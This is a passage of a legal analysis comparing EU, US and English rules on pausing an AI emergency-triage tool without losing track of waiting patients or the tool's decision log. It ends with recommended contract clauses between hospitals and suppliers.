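Claims can arrive long after the minimum period for keeping logs has ended. An injured person generally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and the manufacturer's identity. The manufacturer's liability ends ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. A supplier that deletes its logs after six months may comply with the AI Act but be unable to produce them in court four years later.

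### Does any of this add up to a clean stop?

No European provision explicitly requires that a clinical AI triage system can be paused while keeping the record of its decisions, so the case for this requirement has to combine several provisions.

The case for a clean stop seems the stronger one on the meaning of "safe state". Article 14 says oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, and European courts usually read a provision in the light of its aim. If the software halts and nobody knows which eight patients are waiting for a triage level, the department isn't safe, even though the computer may be harmless. One could reply that the Act speaks of the *system* coming to a halt in a safe state, and that a system that is off and silent has done that.

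The argument about records is weaker, because no article of the Act connects the stop to the log. Overseers do have to be able to detect anomalies and reverse outputs, and the log has to help the hospital monitor the tool. Overseers can't reverse a suggestion they can't find, and they are most likely to need the entries from just before a halt. But Article 12 explicitly requires the logs of remote identification systems to show when each use ends, so a provider could fairly argue that legislators left triage out deliberately.

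Letting nurses ignore a triage tool's suggestions one patient at a time is a weak substitute for a stop function, because it works only for errors they can see. Asking every nurse to distrust every suggestion until the shift ends amounts to pausing the tool without an on-screen notice. A provider who argues that no stop function is needed has better support in the wording of Article 14(4)(e), which requires that overseers be able to intervene *or* interrupt. Some other form of intervention might therefore be enough. Hiding all suggestions could qualify, though in practice that would be close to stopping the tool.

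The most serious objection is that a simple switch and an ordinary log may comply with the law. If the switch hides all suggestions, the nurses go through the registration list by hand, and the log loses its last three entries, a regulator would have trouble finding a breach. The patients are safe, the hospital can still monitor the tool, and the words "as appropriate and proportionate" allow for small imperfections.

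| Part of a clean stop | Best basis in European law | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| A way to halt the tool | Article 14(4)(e) | Fairly strong |
| No patient without a known status | "Safe state", read with the aim of Article 14 | Good, but untested |
| An entry in the log for the halt itself | Article 12 | Arguable |
| No lost or altered entries | Article 12 and the GDPR's rules on loss of data | Weak for a few entries, stronger if patients suffer from the gap |
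| Conditions for restarting | None | None |

European law therefore probably requires a stop that keeps patients safe, but probably not one that leaves a perfect record. Anyone who wants that record has to require it in the contract.

Legal scholars have not settled the question. The title of Lena Enqvist's 2023 article on human oversight in the Act includes the words "What, When and by Whom?" A charge nurse needs to know much the same things, but Enqvist wrote before the EU had adopted the final text. Perez cites her article and a forthcoming commentary on Article 14 by Melanie Fink to support his view that the law on stopping AI lags behind the engineering. He says work on human oversight studies the roles people play in automated decisions but does not treat the stop itself as something for the law to design.

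The gap also exists outside Europe. Perez surveyed forty instruments of AI governance from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements to stop a system, and none fully specifies how to coordinate the stop, what to preserve or when operation may resume. The survey covers rules for AI, so it may understate what general law adds. European hospitals are also subject to the GDPR, and medical device makers have their own ban on altering evidence. But general law doesn't specify when a stopped system may restart.

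Perez's example of a restart is the return of two Anthropic models that the company withdrew in June 2026. Access returned in stages, and the public model was available worldwide again on 1 July, after Anthropic trained a filter to block the misuse that had worried the government. He notes that rules on stopping AI almost entirely omit such staged returns. He would also give supervising authorities and independent evaluators an enforceable right to see the evidence on which a stop must be based. In a hospital, much of that evidence would be the decision log.

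Technical standards could settle some of this sooner than the courts, because under the AI Act a provider who follows an official European standard is presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers. CEN now calls EN 18229-1 "Part 1: Logging", and the scope of the draft that went to a vote on 28 May 2026 mentions only logging. The original plan was for it to cover transparency and human oversight as well, which made it a likely place to define a safe stop. A supplier can now follow the standard without learning how to stop its product. The European Commission also plans guidelines on the high-risk requirements, which could define a safe state for a tool that only gives advice.

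## What American and British rules require

The United States has no equivalent of the stop-button requirement in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. Congress has not enacted a general law on stopping AI, according to Perez, although a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act was introduced in July 2026. An American hospital has to piece together any duty to stop its triage tool cleanly from rules on medical devices, privacy, emergency care and record software. England comes closer, because two NHS standards call for suppliers and hospitals to document what could go wrong with a system, including what happens when it is unavailable.

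### When triage software is a medical device in America

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. A 2016 law excludes some software that supports clinicians' decisions, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets that exclusion. To be excluded, software must not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from measuring equipment. It must work with ordinary medical information and offer a health professional recommendations, not directives. The professional must also be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely mainly on the software. Software that fails any of these conditions is a device.

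The invented department's tool probably meets the FDA's test for inputs, because the FDA generally treats routine vital signs from a single visit as ordinary information. But it treats hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings as a pattern, so a version that kept monitoring patients in the waiting room would fail that test.

To support independent review, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state the intended use, the inputs and the data quality they need, and how the developer built and tested the algorithm. The output should also flag missing, corrupted or unexpected values for the patient. The invented tool showed only "oxygen normal". A screen that showed "oxygen 97%, measured at 16:59" would have given the nurse a chance to catch the error at 17:43.

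A better screen would still not exempt the tool. The FDA considers that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision can't meet the condition on independent review, because the professional is unlikely to have time for one. The agency adds that urgency makes automation bias worse. Its examples of devices include a sepsis alarm and an algorithm that indicates whether to transfer a stroke patient to a major centre. It is lenient towards software that predicts someone's risk of heart trouble, unless the prediction covers the next 24 hours. A triage tool is therefore very probably a device if it estimates patients' risk of death or intensive care and the nurse using it has three to five minutes per patient.

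Some doubt remains because the FDA has never settled which decisions are "time critical", as Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out. A triage tool has to pick out level 2 patients, who can't wait, even if a supplier could argue that the same tool's choice between levels 4 and 5 for a sprained ankle isn't urgent.

More time would not make the review reliable either. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 40 clinicians assessed 200 knee-ligament cases. With AI, their accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4%, but they still accepted some of its mistakes. This automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the remaining errors, or between one and two wrong diagnoses in every hundred.

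The exclusion covers only software for health professionals. A telephone agent that advised patients directly would be a device, though it is less clear whether sending a caller to the appointments desk counts as advice.

### What device status adds

Classifying a triage system as a medical device creates duties on security, changes and reporting, most of which fall on the supplier. It does not explicitly require anyone to provide a way to stop the system.

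The FDA's cybersecurity guidance recommends that makers of connected devices log security events, preserve evidence for investigators, protect critical functions during an attack and let an authorised user restore a trusted configuration. A tool that loses its newest log entries in a power cut is hard to reconcile with that advice. But the logging advice is meant to catch intruders, so it does not cover a nurse accepting level 3 or an oxygen feed freezing without an attack.

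A *predetermined change control plan* lets a supplier agree changes to its AI with the FDA in advance. The plan describes the changes, the tests that each must pass and the risks. If the plan covers retraining, the supplier could release a corrected model 3.3 without a new application, provided that the model passes those tests. The plan is useful when the fault is in the model, but it does not govern when a hospital may switch an unchanged model 3.2 back on.

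If a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, the hospital must tell the manufacturer within ten working days. It must also report deaths to the FDA. Reporting a malfunction that injured nobody is voluntary, so if a nurse rechecks the breathless man in time, the device rules don't oblige the hospital to tell anyone about the frozen feed. The manufacturer must report malfunctions that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if they happened again, but only once it learns of them.

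### Privacy law and the emergency department's log

HIPAA is the main American health-privacy law. Its Security Rule protects electronic health information at hospitals and at the suppliers that handle it for them. Three of the rule's duties matter when a triage system is paused.

Under *audit controls*, a hospital must be able to record and examine activity in systems that hold this information. The rule doesn't list what to record, so a log of who opened which chart might well satisfy it without including any triage suggestions.

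HIPAA's duty of *integrity* requires protecting health information from improper alteration or destruction, which is a good argument against a halt that erases the end of the log. The consequences are milder than in Europe, however, because HIPAA's breach-reporting rules concern information that the wrong people obtain or use. A hospital that only loses entries in a crash normally does not have to notify anyone.

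*Contingency planning* covers backups, recovery and working in an emergency. It applies to events that damage systems, such as a fire or a system failure, and a charge nurse who pauses a running tool doesn't damage it. The required emergency plan is about keeping data secure while normal systems are down, and it doesn't determine who triages the eight unfinished cases.

In January 2025 the government proposed a stricter rule. Hospitals would need written procedures for restoring certain systems within 72 hours, and suppliers would have to notify hospitals within 24 hours of activating a contingency plan. It would also end the category of "addressable" measures, which a hospital may now replace or leave out if it documents a good reason. Testing the contingency plan is currently one of these measures. McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027*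 (2026) reports that the government, which had aimed for May 2026, has moved the project to its list of long-term actions. According to Clark Hill's *HIPAA Security Rule Update Delayed Until 2027*, the extra time could mean officials are considering a narrower version.

The Emergency Medical Treatment and Labor Act of 1986 does the most to protect the waiting patients. It requires any hospital that takes part in Medicare and has an emergency department to offer a medical screening examination to everyone who comes in asking for care. Medicare's rules also require the hospital to keep a central log of these people and what happened to them. Triage doesn't count as the screening examination, but a hospital that loses track of someone during a pause may never give them one. Staff can check against the 54 names in the central log, but it doesn't show that 8 of those patients are still waiting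 for a triage level.

### Record software, and a rule in retreat

ONC, the US federal office for health information technology, runs a voluntary certification programme for developers of electronic record systems. Hospitals need certified software to take part in Medicare's interoperability programmes. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) explains that since January 2025, certified software that includes a predictive tool has had to give users access to 31 facts about the tool. They include who built and paid for it, what data it was trained on, its known risks, and how to maintain and monitor it. Developers also had to apply risk management to such tools.

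A new rule, HTI-5, drops both requirements. It takes effect on 28 December 2026, apart from a few provisions that follow on 1 January, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*. ONC argues in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) that developers will have more time for what their customers need. The 31 facts would have helped an informatics lead judge whether a fault lay in the model or in the data, but none of them covered how to stop the tool.

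The proposed HTI-5 rule would have removed 34 of the 60 certification criteria, including the one on audit reports (Holland & Knight, 2026). The final version removes 14, and Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that it preserves the basic privacy and security requirements. Under one of these, the record system must not be able to change, overwrite or delete its own audit log, and must be able to detect tampering. This is the closest American rules come to the append-only log and its hash chain, but the audit log mainly records who viewed or changed patient information. A triage tool that a hospital buys separately may have no certificate, in which case nothing in the certification programme protects its decision log.

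### The right to override, and some voluntary advice

There were 1,262 state AI bills across the country in 2025 and 1,219 in 2026 by early June, according to slides from the Kansas Hospital Association (2026). Several enacted state laws require a human clinical review before an insurer refuses to pay for treatment. A 2025 Texas law lets practitioners use AI to help with a diagnosis if they review the records the AI creates and tell their patients they are using it.

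Laws of this kind keep a clinician in charge of one patient's case, so they protect overriding the system's decision for that patient but not pausing the system. Perez finds that state AI statutes require reporting, assessment or disclosure but don't give anyone the power to halt a running system. He looked at laws about AI, so older laws on nursing practice or hospital licensing may give more support to a nurse who refuses to use a tool she distrusts.

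In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, published guidance on AI with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group. It recommends clear governance, monitoring in proportion to a tool's risk, and confidential reporting of safety events. The guidance is voluntary and leaves each hospital to decide how to suspend a tool, though an accreditor's advice can later become an accreditation requirement. The AI risk framework of NIST, the federal standards institute, is also voluntary but addresses stopping more directly. It recommends that organisations have a way to switch off AI that isn't performing as intended, and that they assign responsibility for doing so.

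### England's two safety files

In England, two standards cover health IT systems: DCB0129 applies to suppliers and DCB0160 to the organisations that use the systems. Each supplier and user organisation appoints a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician with training in risk management, and keeps two main documents. The *hazard log* lists what could harm a patient, how severe and how likely the harm is, and what controls it. The *safety case* is an argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for its intended use. A supplier whose product is a medical device has usually done similar work under ISO 14971, the international standard for device risk, but NHS England says such suppliers must still meet DCB0129.

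Losing a system is a hazard like any other, so the standards suit a clean stop well even though they don't mention one. The invented department's hazard logs might contain these entries.

| Hazard (invented example) | Supplier's control | Hospital's control |
|---|---|---|
| An old oxygen reading makes a patient look well | Tool rejects readings taken before the patient registered | Feed passes on the time of each measurement |
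| A pause leaves patients without a level | Screen lists every unfinished case | Rota names a second triage nurse |
| A score arrives after the pause | Every result carries a period number | Gate rejects old numbers, and staff test it |
| The halt destroys log entries | Tool stores each entry before showing the suggestion | Hospital keeps its own copy of the log |

After the freeze, the hospital would record an incident and review its entry for old readings. If the team had rated the hazard as very unlikely, it would have to raise the rating and add a control. The hospital would also need to revise the safety case if it relied on nurses to catch wrong suggestions, since they may have missed some. The safety officer should see the revised documents before the tool goes back into use. These steps give the restart a recognised place in the paperwork, which neither American rules nor the AI Act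 provides.

NHS England's pages differ on how binding the standards are. *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* describes compliance as legally required. *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* is more exact. It states that, for now, health bodies must "have regard to" the standards, which means they have to take them seriously and need a good reason to depart from them. Changes to the law in July 2025 and February 2026 created a duty to comply with information standards and allowed that duty to cover IT suppliers, but NHS England expects to use these powers only in future versions of the standards.

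The current versions of both standards date from 2018 and have not yet been replaced. A consultation on them ran until 11 September 2026, according to NHS Digital's *Clinical Risk Management*. Participants in NHS England's 11 focus groups wanted the standards to remain mandatory. They also said that the standards lacked rules on governing AI, that monitoring after launch needed strengthening, and that compliance was not checked well enough. A hospital can therefore leave its hazard log unreviewed after a tool goes live.

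### Britain's device regulator and the NHS record

In September 2025 the MHRA set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in health care. The agency also runs the AI Airlock, a scheme in which developers and regulators test how such products should meet the rules. Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* describes broader draft regulations, expected to be adopted in December 2026, that would introduce risk-based classes and stricter safety and documentation requirements. The law firm's summary mentions no duties specific to AI.

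The draft would also let British assessors rely on assessments from Australia, Canada and the United States. A triage tool could then reach an English hospital based largely on an American review that did not require a stop function. Additional British requirements would still apply, and DCB0160 would still require the hospital to consider how the tool could fail.

The NHS records code generally requires hospitals to keep an adult's record for eight years after the last treatment, and a child's until at least the 25th birthday. It is less clear whether a decision log counts as part of the record. It probably should count when it holds the only explanation of why a man with an oxygen saturation of 88% was placed at triage level 3.

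### The frozen oxygen feed under both systems

Suppose the invented department were in Ohio, or in Leeds. The same freeze would lead to different duties.

| After the freeze | United States | England |
|---|---|---|
| What the hospital must be able to do | Screen everyone who comes for emergency care. No explicit duty to halt the tool | Provide safe care, and show in its hazard log how it controls a faulty or absent tool |
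| What it must keep | Patient records, the central log and a record of system activity | Patient records, the hazard log, the safety case and a record of incidents |
| For how long | At least five years for patient records under Medicare, often longer under state law. Six years for documents that HIPAA requires | Eight years for most adult records. The safety documents last as long as the system |
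| Whom it must tell | The manufacturer of a serious injury, and also the FDA of a death | The patient, if the fault caused or may yet cause at least moderate harm. NHS bodies also record safety events nationally |

In Ohio, it is debatable whether HIPAA's six-year retention period covers raw activity logs, because it applies to documents such as policies and required assessments. In Leeds, the law on candour would require the hospital to tell the breathless man what happened and apologise if he suffered moderate harm while waiting. If a nurse found him before he was harmed, neither legal system would clearly require anyone to tell him. In Britain, the manufacturer must also report serious incidents, normally within 15 days, or within 10 days after a death.

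The English hospital has more to write before the tool starts, and that work helps it more when the tool is paused at 18:30. The American hospital has firmer individual duties because HIPAA and the emergency-care law are binding and carry penalties, but neither law was written for pausing an AI triage system during a shift.

### Whether general duties are enough

These general duties arguably already require hospitals to pause the system without losing track of patients or their records. To screen every patient, a hospital has to know who is waiting, and its duty to protect health information rules out a switch that destroys that information. Medicare requires entries in a patient's record to be complete, dated, timed and signed by the person responsible, which covers much of what staff need when they later type in paper forms. Negligence law covers some of the rest, because a court will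 ask what a reasonable hospital would have done, and that standard rises as more hospitals plan their pauses. On this view, a special rule about AI would mostly add paperwork.

The argument works well for the patients but is weaker for the decision log. As with the GDPR, a duty to protect records doesn't require anyone to create them, and none of these rules plainly requires a record of what appeared on the nurse's screen.

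The British system's greatest weakness is that it splits the duties between organisations. The hospital is responsible for the frozen feed, and the supplier for the model that used it. The supplier may record in its hazard log that the hospital provides current readings, while the hospital records in its own log that the tool rejects old ones. Both logs can look complete even though nobody checks the age of a reading. DCB0160 gives a careful safety officer the chance to compare them and notice the gap. No American rule brings the supplier and hospital together in this way, and HTI-5 removes some of the information the hospital would need.

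Professional bodies and lawyers seem to agree that responsibility has to be divided deliberately. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, reports that the American Medical Association wants separate responsibilities for physicians, developers and care organisations. In PYMNTS's *Hospitals Can't Outsource AI Accountability* (2026), the lawyer Alaap Shah says that hospitals can't outsource responsibility to their suppliers. A contract can still set out which tasks each party performs.

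### What to put in the contract

The most important clause gives the hospital the right to pause the tool at any time, without permission or penalty. It should also exclude pauses from any promised hours of running or use, since otherwise a manager may have a financial reason to discourage pausing. If the supplier can cut off the tool remotely, it should have to telephone the charge nurse, before the cut-off if possible.

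Each organisation may leave a fault for the other to catch, so for each input the contract should name one party to check that the value is current. The supplier could do this for the oxygen feed, because its software receives every reading just before the model uses it, and the hospital would pass on the measurement times. The supplier should also agree to report, within hours, any fault it finds at another customer. Otherwise the invented department may never hear of a fault that injured nobody, because the other hospitals had no duty to report it.

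The contract should list what the log must record, including what the screen displayed and every pause, and require the supplier to copy the log to the hospital continuously. A right to request the log later isn't enough when a nurse needs ten names from it the same evening. The supplier should keep the old model for as long as the hospital keeps the log. HIPAA requires contracts with suppliers that handle patient data to provide for the return or destruction of the data when the contract ends, where feasible. American hospitals need to check this clause, because if it says "destroy" and the hospital has no copy, the log will be lost when the hospital changes supplier.

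The parties should also agree to test the pause together once a year, including the rejection of a late score. A large hospital group can probably insist on all this. A small hospital may have to accept the supplier's standard terms. If so, it should ask for the continuous copy of the log first, because it can arrange most of the other protections itself.
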